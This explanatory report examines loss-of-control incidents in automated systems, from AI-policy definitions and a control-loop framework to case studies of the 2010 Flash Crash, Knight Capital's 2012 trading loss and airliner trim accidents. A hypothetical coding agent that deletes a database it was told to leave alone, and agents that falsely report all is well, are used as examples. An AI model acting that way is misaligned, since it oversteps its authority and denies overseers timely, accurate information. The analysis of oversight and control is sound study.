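# Loss-of-control incidents in automated systems without superhuman capability

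## What it means to lose control of an automated system

Operators lose control of an automated system when it keeps acting outside what they authorised and they cannot detect, stop or correct this in time. The phrase "loss of control" is older than artificial intelligence, and its meaning varies by industry. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the car industry that a vehicle has left the line its driver chose. In the nuclear industry it covers anything from a runaway chain reaction to a missing radioactive source. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed these uses and found none that would carry over to AI. In AI policy the phrase now mostly refers to the future danger of machines more capable than people escaping human direction. But systems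 that are not generally more capable than people have already exceeded their limits in stock markets, aircraft, social networks and company computers.

### Control as a loop

Engineers describe control as a loop. People set a goal for a system and limits on how it may pursue that goal. They watch what it does, step in when it strays, and check whether that worked. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) reduces the loop to sensing, decision-making and intervention, following the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s. It adds setting and resetting goals as a separate requirement, because an operator who can no longer change a system's goal has lost an important part of control, even if the system runs perfectly.

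Control can be lost at any step between sensing a problem and acting on it. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the unreliable readings eventually led to the loss of the aircraft. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her in 2018, but its software failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. In 1986, NASA's managers, under schedule pressure, launched the space shuttle Challenger even though engineers had identified the danger that cold posed to its seals. The action itself can also fail, as when a car's brakes don't work or the driver presses them too late.

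A control loop can have every link intact and still be too weak or too slow to control the system. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby expressed this as the law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it will meet. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that has no broken parts but fails to control the temperature because it takes a reading only once a year.

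People usually lose control of an automated system because they have too little time to intervene. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that write code inside the companies that develop them. It defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes such a system makes soon enough to prevent serious harm. The paper models a generic company, based on public documents, whose monitoring lags by 30 minutes. Even if that monitoring works as designed, it can be useless against a system that can cause serious harm in five minutes. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published safety frameworks name someone with the authority to widen a model's deployment but nobody with matching authority to narrow it.

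People can lose control of an outcome without the machine or anything else gaining it. This can happen when a fast or erratic process disrupts the means they used to control it.

### The systems concerned

Some systems that escaped control were ordinary programs following fixed rules. Most of the newer ones use language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is an AI model that completes a task by taking many steps with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Because an agent can take wrong actions as well as write wrong text, developers often run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

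Developers also test models outside ordinary use, in evaluations of what a model can do or tends to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats capabilities and propensities as separate contributors to the risk. Capabilities include a great ability to operate autonomously, while propensities indicate whether a system would use its capabilities to undermine human control. A model may be able to switch off its own monitoring but never do so unasked, and a less capable model may try often and fail.

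Designers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they have the system optimise a proxy, a measurable substitute such as clicks or a test score. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a chatbot trained to raise users' satisfaction ratings. It can learn to agree with whatever users say, even when they are dangerously mistaken, and still get excellent ratings. An operator who judges the chatbot by those ratings sees nothing to correct, so a bad proxy damages the sensing link of the loop as well as the goal.

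### One deleted database, several definitions

Gruetzemacher (2026) acknowledges in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that no definition of AI loss of control is generally accepted, then chooses one. A small example illustrates the disagreement. A company lets a coding agent work on its software and tells it to leave the live database alone, but the agent deletes the database. Staff notice within the hour, revoke the agent's access without difficulty, and restore everything from a backup by evening.

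Stix and colleagues would call this a deviation, the lowest of their three degrees. They sort events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, with human extinction as the main case. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, and they do not consider anything below it loss of control. The figure is an old US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.

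Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They classified eight as bounded and four as strict. Because they found no small events, they infer that the term does not cover them. This inference is weak, because people who write scenarios about AI tend to write about disasters, and the absence may reflect that habit more than the nature of losing control. They also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot distinguish a low-cost failure that nobody could stop for a month from an equally costly one that was stopped quickly.

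Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which a system has diverged so far from authorised constraints that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. The agent in the example plainly diverged from its constraints. Its operators failed to prevent the deletion, but they constrained the agent afterwards and reverted the damage, so the case does not meet the definition. IST would treat it as a warning sign, and has a scale of warning levels for such cases.

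The EU's definition of loss of control has legal consequences. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, gives providers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It lists loss of control among the risks they must assess and describes it as the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers the deleted database, because the company told the agent to leave the database alone and it did not. Stix and colleagues argue against the literal reading, and their argument is stronger here. Under the Code, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and the deletion of one company's database does not meet that test. The Code also tells readers to settle doubts about the list by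 considering the probability and severity of harm, which supports the narrower reading. Finally, the Code defines a risk rather than a type of incident, so a deletion can be evidence about the risk without being an instance of it.

The strictest definition comes from the international expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same words. Stix and colleagues pointed out that this definition did not address cases where people could regain control, but only at enormous cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers those cases. In the definition that Gruetzemacher quotes from it, regaining control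 must be "either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes incidents where people can regain control by revoking one agent's access.

The definitions give even more different results if the staff stop the agent just as quickly but have no backup, so the data are permanently lost.

| Definition | What decides the matter | Database restored | Data gone for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues (Apollo Research) | Severity, and difficulty of interrupting the harm | Deviation | Still a deviation |
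| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (IST) | Whether operators can prevent, constrain or revert the outcome | No | Arguably yes |
| European Commission (Code of Practice) | Reliable direction, modification and shutdown, with large market impact | Only on a literal reading | Only on a literal reading |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Cost of regaining control of the system | No | No |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Whether people can act before serious harm | No | Yes, if the company suffers serious harm |

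The definitions differ partly on whether control includes the ability to undo harm. IST and Carlucci and colleagues include it. In Apollo's scheme, persistence depends only on how hard it is to halt further harm, so the missing backup does not affect it. The definitions also differ on how large the harm must be. Carlucci and colleagues count serious harm to a single organisation, while Apollo's threshold is a national event.

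A high threshold sensibly keeps regulators from raising the alarm over every misbehaving program, but it leaves very little to study for anyone who wants to know how control fails. It seems better to settle first whether the loop failed, and to ask separately how much harm the failure did. The restored database then counts as a brief, minor failure. The agent overstepped, and its operators noticed too late to prevent the deletion but early enough to undo it. Chin and colleagues would add that control exists at several levels. The company lost control of a low-level goal, keeping the database intact, but not of the higher-level goal of staying in business.

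### Malfunction, misuse, attack and choice

A malfunction is a part that does not work as its makers intended. Most malfunctions never become losses of control because someone corrects them, for example by restarting a crashed program. Control can also be lost without a malfunction. Safety engineers have long known, as Carlucci and colleagues stress, that hazards can arise from the way components interact even when no component has failed. For example, when a microphone is placed in front of its own loudspeaker, both devices work as intended, but the sound rises to a shriek because the output keeps returning as input. Such a feedback loop, in which a process alters its own later input, lets small effects grow.

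Misuse differs from loss of control because the system does what its operator wants, and the harm comes from the operator's intent. A criminal who directs an agent to break into a bank has it under control. The European Commission accordingly lists large-scale cyberattacks as a risk separate from loss of control. The two can overlap, however. Somebody who deliberately releases a highly autonomous system and then cannot recall it has misused it and then lost control of it. The *Singapore Consensus* includes cases of such deliberate release. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 sorts scenarios by whether an AI system actively undermines human control and, if it does, whether somebody designed or instructed it to.

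In defence and cybersecurity, "loss of control" often means that an outsider has broken into a system and taken it over from its owners. In this report, an attack becomes a loss of control only when the system's behaviour goes beyond what either the owners or the attacker can direct. If the attacker can still direct the system, the control loop works under a different person, and the remedy is ordinary security.

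A company's deliberate choice is the hardest case to distinguish from a loss of control. Suppose that a platform's managers learn that their recommendation program spreads harmful material, can change it, and leave it alone because it earns money. The managers are still in control, though users may feel that nobody is. As Chin and colleagues insist, control is always control by someone in particular, so a company can keep control that the public never had. The choice would become a loss of control if the managers tried to reverse it and failed, either because the harm continued after they changed the program or because the business had come to depend on the program so heavily that they could no longer switch it off. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish losing control *of* AI, where a system bypasses the measures meant to hold it, from losing control *to* AI, where people hand over decisions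 bit by bit. The second can happen entirely through deliberate choices, each reversible when it was made.

### Capability short of superhuman

In this report, "superhuman" means better than skilled people at nearly everything needed to keep or regain control. That includes noticing that something is wrong, working out what it is, cutting off access or power, repairing the damage, and persuading others to help. Trading programs have been faster than people for decades, and the best AI models of 2026 beat most people at mathematics, but neither ability alone makes a system superhuman in this sense. A trading program may act a thousand times faster than its supervisor, but it cannot stop an engineer from disconnecting it. Any harm it does happens before the engineer reacts.

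Some narrow skills affect human control of a model more than others. Skill at finding weaknesses in software might give a model direct power over the people who run its computers, while skill at proving theorems would not. The comparison also depends on who supervises the model. A model that a well-staffed laboratory would catch within minutes could outmatch a small firm's only administrator without being superhuman in any general sense. The boundary between systems with and without superhuman capability is therefore blurred, and it will blur further as models gain skills that affect human control.

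Researchers disagree about whether loss of control requires superhuman capability. Stix and colleagues found that some authors tie it to systems more intelligent than humans and others to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose varying degrees of control through AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. This follows easily from their broad definition of control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, under which a journal overwhelmed by AI-written fake submissions has lost some control. The conclusion also holds under a narrower definition, because a system only has to defeat one link of the control loop for long enough to do damage. Speed alone, or an instrument that nobody is reading, can be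 enough.

### Four questions for any case

The loop yields four questions that can be put to any incident, whatever the technology.

1. Was the action unauthorised?
2. Could people see it?
3. Could they stop it?
4. Did the system's own behaviour make stopping it harder?

Requiring that an action be unauthorised excludes misuse by an operator and a company's deliberate decisions, but it is often unclear what has been authorised. An agent told to leave a database alone clearly acts without authorisation if it deletes it. If the agent was instead told to tidy up old files and given access to everything, much of the mistake lies with the people who set it up that way. People must also see what the system is doing in practice, and a log that records every step is little use if nobody opens it until the next day. They must be able to stop the system in time, and the stop must take effect. In the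 example of the restored database, the action was unauthorised and the staff saw it only once the deletion was complete, but they could stop the agent as soon as they tried, and it did nothing to obstruct them.

An agent that wrongly reports that all is well delays its operators' response whether the report is a mistake or a deception, and outsiders can usually establish the delay long before the reason. The reason still matters because it affects what operators should do next. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, which includes automated systems that interact too fast for human oversight, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to contain it. A circuit breaker set up in advance, like the automatic halts on a stock exchange, suits the accidental kind because the trouble ends when the connection is cut. If a system adapts to each countermeasure,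 cutting one connection may not be enough, and operators need a planned series of increasingly strong measures.

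## Systems that act faster than people can intervene: automated trading

Operators can lose control of a system that they have every right and means to switch off. This happens when harm builds up faster than they can notice it, find its source and act. The damage depends on how fast the harm grows and how long people take:

*harm ≈ rate of harm × (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)*

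When losses grow by millions of dollars a minute, most of the damage can occur in the time competent people need to read a screen, call a colleague and agree on a cause. Delay is also expensive in slower systems, as with an accounting agent that ran up a large bill, but automated trading has the best-documented cases because exchanges log every transaction and regulators can obtain the logs.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

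On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that no economic news could explain such a brief collapse.

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together and released their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings. In *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title, Kirilenko, Kyle and two colleagues studied the trades of more than 15,000 accounts. The two investigations are not independent, because all four economists had worked for the CFTC and the regulators drew on an early version of their paper.

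The crash started in the E-mini, a contract that investors use to bet on the S&P 500 share index or to insure themselves against a fall in it. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. The program measured how many contracts had changed hands in the previous minute and aimed to sell 9% of that number, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so volume was a convenient proxy for how much the market could absorb.

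At first, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold very little, bought some of the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which did more than a quarter of all E-mini trading on 6 May yet never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. They resold what they bought almost at once, often to one another. Each resale counted as volume, and the selling program set its pace by volume. This created a feedback loop in which the program could sell faster just as the number of buyers willing to hold the contracts was shrinking.

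During the fall, the day's large net sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than its large net buyers bought. Fast and slow intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. Traders who bought the cheap futures and simultaneously sold shares took up much of the rest, and their share sales spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

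At that moment an automatic safeguard on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused the market for five seconds. The safeguard, called Stop Logic, is meant to prevent chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. For the E-mini, the exchange allowed the price to move six index points before Stop Logic paused trading. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new opening price. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

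The pause covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling after 2:45 p.m., partly because there were hardly any buyers for ordinary investors' stop orders. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices.

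### The dispute over the cause

The regulators blamed the combination of nervous traders, falling liquidity and one very large sell order that was insensitive to price. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the emphasis on the order, noting that its 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the lowest price, when the fall was steepest, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

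These figures fit the regulators' account, in which the program sold fewer than half its contracts before the pause. They also understate the order's effect on the price, because much of the volume came from traders who bought and promptly resold. A fund that sells 35,000 contracts and buys none back puts far more pressure on the price than a high-frequency firm that trades just as many but ends with the same position it started with. CME Group also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

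In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. Aldrich and colleagues tested this against E-mini orders recorded to the millisecond. Sarao's orders lay far from the current price, and the researchers found that imbalances between buy and sell orders so far away had almost no bearing on later price movements. They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash and that the data were consistent with the large sell order as a cause. They could not rule out that some trading programs reacted to distant orders, because nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked.

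The high-frequency firms are hard to blame for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, while prices were falling on 6 May, the relationship between these firms' holdings and prices did not differ significantly from the previous three days. The firms sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices dropped further. But they were trading much as usual, and an engineer checking their programs might have found no malfunction.

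It is also uncertain whether the pause caused the recovery. CME Group credits the pause with giving traders time to bring in new orders. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that one public data feed reported trades with a growing delay during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the prices they saw, and returned when the labels explained the discrepancy. They call this idea preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

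The sell order in a thin market is still the best-supported explanation. The case for the pause is plausible but weaker, because it rests on a single sequence of events. Specialists with detailed records were still arguing about the cause six years later, so anyone trying to intervene during the steepest part of the fall, which lasted three and a half minutes, was unlikely to identify it in time.

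### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the events in detail.

The New York Stock Exchange was opening a new service for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code for it. The code ran in a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's programmers reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

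Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, a technician installing the new code missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The missed server still held Power Peg, which the new orders would activate and which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

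Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The first emails came about 89 minutes before the opening, almost twice as long as the incident itself lasted, and a repair in that time could have prevented the loss.

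Once trading began, the defective code turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not send that information to the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.

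Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each one came from. In terms of the formula, staff noticed the problem almost immediately but spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it.

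In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is a natural response to a software fault, but here it exposed Power Peg on those servers too, and more customer orders triggered it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the technicians diagnosed the fault while the system kept trading.

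Averaged over 45 minutes, Knight's $460 million loss comes to about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The true rate was probably uneven, since the failed repair spread the fault to more servers. At the average rate, a firm that disconnected after five minutes would have lost about $51 million. A 30-minute delay, the monitoring lag in the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, would have cost about $307 million. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that pace Knight would have passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second of trading.

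### Limits and pauses that work at machine speed

No person could have enforced that limit by hand, but pre-trade controls can enforce it automatically. They check each order before it reaches the exchange and reject it if it is too large, too far from the market price, a likely duplicate, or more than the firm can afford. These controls work even when nobody understands the fault, so a cap on Knight's total exposure would have blocked further orders whether the cause was old code, a typing error or fraud.

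The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, had required US brokers to have such limits since July 2011. Knight had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Its cap on order prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had. Its compliance reviews did not cover the possibility that SMARS might malfunction.

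Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. It corrected the fault behind that loss but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement of the rule.

Circuit breakers apply to a market rather than a single firm. They suspend trading when prices move too far or too fast, giving people and programs time to reconsider their orders. Pauses under CME's current version, Velocity Logic, typically last 2 to 10 seconds, according to Topstep, a firm that serves futures traders. That is long enough for other programs to supply new orders but far too short for a person to investigate. Pauses for whole stock markets last longer.

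On 6 November 2026, South Korea's circuit breaker halted trading in the shares of the Korea Exchange's main index, the KOSPI, for 20 minutes. It was the tenth halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The rule requires the index to stay more than 8% below the previous day's close for a full minute, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kospi's 8.55% Plunge and Circuit Breaker* (2026) explains, and the halt came about three minutes after the market opened. Shortly after trading resumed, the exchange also restricted automated selling, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). This restriction, known as a sidecar, holds back program orders and leaves other trading open. In October the exchange had used a sidecar to restrict automated buying for five minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Korea Exchange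 Pauses Program Buy Orders as KOSPI 200 Futures Rise 5%*.

The November halt worked as designed, but the problem was different from the one in 2010. Investors were selling because US technology shares had fallen on fears that the midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres. A pause can bring back buyers who left because prices had stopped making sense, but it cannot remove a reason to sell. On 23 June the KOSPI fell 9.99% despite a 20-minute halt. Nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the halt, so ten halts in a year are good evidence that the mechanism operates reliably, but much weaker evidence of how much harm it prevents.

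Automatic risk limits can deepen a market fall when they force funds to sell. 虎嗅网's *跌停潮之后* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site about that summer's technology sell-off, argues that automated funds amplified the fall but did not start it. Many of these funds use similar risk limits, which force them to sell together in an extreme market. Each fund is trying to protect itself, but the combined selling deepens the losses for all of them. A limit that blocks new orders, like the one Knight lacked, does not have this effect.

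The danger is greatest when an automatic rule in one market relies on a price from another. On 28 July 2026, a single share in the chipmaker SK hynix sold for about 29% below its previous close on Nextrade, a South Korean trading platform, before the main market opened. Hyperliquid, an overseas cryptocurrency exchange, used that price as the reference for its contracts on the share. Within two minutes, it automatically closed about $60 million of its customers' bets that the price would rise. 金融界's *1股SK海力士触发6000万美元爆仓后，韩国Nextrade紧急叫停盘前极限价格下单* (2026) reports that about 960 accounts were involved and that the firm behind the contracts promised full compensation.

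Eleven shares traded at 30% below the previous close on 6 August. This time Nextrade's safeguard replaced continuous trading with a two-minute auction, and the fall quickly shrank to between 3% and 4%. Hyperliquid closed only about $230,000 of bets. The safeguard was only part of the reason, because the first episode had already wiped out most of the bets made with borrowed money. Nextrade then announced a pre-trade limit that temporarily bans orders at the most extreme permitted price before the main market opens. As in 2010, a pause in one market did little to protect another that had no matching safeguard.

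Tighter limits can block absurd prices, but they can also block a correct price when a company's value really has changed. Participants at an SEC discussion of round-the-clock share trading warned that proposed price bands could leave shares trading at unrealistic values (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*).

### Were these ordinary software faults?

Knight botched an installation, and a fund manager used a crude selling program. Both incidents can be described as a loss of control because the effects were not contained, though a sceptic could find the term too grand. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to the router, the same missed server would probably have caused only a small loss.

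Judged by the four control-loop questions, Knight's control loop fairly clearly failed. The orders were unauthorised, since customers had asked for 212 trades and Knight had never meant to make millions of trades. Staff could see the positions but not their source. They had the authority to disconnect the router but did not do so in time. The loss was well below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues begin to speak of loss of control, but the failure lasted 45 minutes and the firm suffered serious harm.

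The Flash Crash is harder to classify. Waddell & Reed authorised its sale and chose to set no price limit, and the other firms were running their own programs as they intended. Nobody authorised the combined result, but the market as a whole had no operator who could have lost control of it. No part had obviously broken, which fits the view that some accidents result from a system's design. The exchange was the closest thing to an operator, and it regained control of the E-mini through a safeguard it had set up beforehand. The disorder lasted longer in individual shares, which lacked that safeguard. Calling the whole episode a loss of control is reasonable only if control means keeping the market orderly, which was the joint responsibility of the exchanges and regulators.

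The fourth question is whether a system's own behaviour made it harder to stop. At Knight it did, in a limited way. The flood of trades slowed the monitoring screen and made its reports inaccurate, which made the fault harder for staff to understand. But the router did not respond to their efforts or reverse anything they did. The repair that backfired was their own mistake, and the unwanted trading ended when Knight stopped sending the orders.

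## Automation that undoes its operators' corrections: flight control

Unlike Knight's router, which never reversed anything its staff did, some automated systems undo their operators' corrections. In its simplest form, this resistance to correction requires only a fixed rule that responds to the correction as it would to a gust of wind. The machine needs no goal of its own and no model of the operator. Three airliners crashed after conflicts of this kind, in 1994, 2018 and 2019, killing 610 people.

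All three conflicts involved the aircraft's tail. A pilot who pushes or pulls the controls moves the elevators, small hinged surfaces that tip the nose down or up. The elevators are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface that also tilts. Pilots and autopilots trim the aircraft, which means adjusting the stabiliser so that nobody has to keep pushing or pulling. If the stabiliser tilts too far the wrong way, the elevators can no longer compensate.

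### Nagoya, 1994

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next. At 8:14:05 p.m., at about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the lever for go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it, but neither pilot managed to do so. Thirteen seconds after the mistake, one of them switched on both autopilots, though the recordings don't show who did it or why.

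The crew still wanted to land, but the autopilots were now commanding a climb. The first officer pushed the control wheel forward, as the captain repeatedly told him to. On this aircraft, a hard push overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators but not of the stabiliser. As long as the push kept the aircraft from climbing, the autopilot trimmed the nose up. In about 18 seconds it moved the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to the limit. For a while the elevators and stabiliser roughly cancelled each other out and the aircraft descended towards the runway, which made the conflict harder to notice.

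The first officer switched off the autopilots at 8:14:49, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. Two seconds later he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. A separate stall protection then increased engine thrust because the wing's angle to the airflow was too steep. With the stabiliser so far out of position, the extra thrust raised the nose further. The captain took the controls at 8:15:03, then gave up the landing eight seconds later and applied full thrust, which raised the nose even more. The nose rose to about 40 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground at 8:15:45, 100 seconds after the first officer touched the lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

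The autopilot had done what its designers specified, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. The Commission's computer simulation of the stabiliser closely matched the recorded movement.

The A300's manual gave confusing guidance on overriding the autopilot in go-around mode. It cautioned pilots against overriding a working autopilot but also presented the override as protection against a faulty one, and it did not explain how to tell the two situations apart. It also did not explain that a pilot could clear the words "go around" from the display while part of the mode stayed active. The commission thought the captain's experience with the Boeing 747 might have led him to believe that he could override the autopilot.

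A warning tone might have helped. During the A300-600's development, a tone sounded whenever the stabiliser kept moving, whether a pilot or the autopilot was trimming. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus removed the tone whenever the autopilot was in command. That left the pilots, in a dark cockpit, with a position indicator and two turning wheels beside their seats to show that the stabiliser was moving.

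Airbus also knew about the problem. In serious incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991, pilots' inputs had conflicted with automatic control of the stabiliser. In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the wheel above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as recommended rather than mandatory, so China Airlines decided to install it the next time each flight computer needed repair, but none did before the crash. The commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft from getting so badly out of trim.

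The crew lacked knowledge more than the ability to intervene. They could disconnect the autopilots, as the first officer eventually did, and they could have trimmed the stabiliser back by hand. The captain knew the name of the mode and pointed it out to the first officer twice, but he apparently did not know what it was doing to the stabiliser. By the time he felt the force on the wheel, 42 seconds were left.

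### Lion Air flight 610

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It was meant to improve the aircraft's handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it trimmed the nose down when a sensor reported too high an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

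On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. A repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor, and an engineer had fitted it the day before. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, MCAS first acted about two minutes into the flight, when the crew retracted the flaps. They soon extended the flaps again, which disabled it. After they retracted the flaps a second time, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands over the remaining six and a half minutes, about one every 15 seconds, and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots.

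The pilots' corrections worked, but only briefly. A switch on the control wheel let them stop MCAS and trim the nose back up. Using the switch also reset the software, and five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS acted again if the sensor still showed a high angle. According to KNKT, the design assumed that pilots would trim all the way back each time. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, identified a further weakness when it reviewed the aircraft. As the FAA (2020) explains, each command moved the stabiliser by a set increment regardless of its current position, so repeated commands could add up to more than the elevators could counter. If every round is alike, the arithmetic is simple:

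*trim after n rounds = starting trim − n × (nose-down movement − nose-up correction)*

A pilot who fully reverses each movement can go on indefinitely. A pilot who falls slightly short loses ground every time.

The captain mostly offset MCAS's commands, holding the trim at around 5 units, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down. He then handed the controls to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. In the last 54 seconds, MCAS trimmed down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed up for about 10. His corrections fell short by an average of about 1.3 units per MCAS command, and after four commands the trim had dropped from 5.4 units to 0.3. He pulled on the column with up to 46 kilograms of force, but the aircraft kept descending. All 189 people on board died, about 11 minutes after take-off.

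On earlier 737s, pulling the control column back cut off any nose-down trim, so pulling harder would have had a better chance of working. Boeing disabled that cutoff while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to be able to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling up. As a result, pilots could no longer stop MCAS by pulling back, which was their most instinctive response.

They also had a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The night before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. After an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that they were diving, the captain used these switches. When he later restored the power, the nose dropped again, so he cut the power and left it off. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely in Jakarta. But the captain's written report mentioned only disagreeing instruments and a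 warning light, not the runaway stabiliser or the switches that had stopped it.

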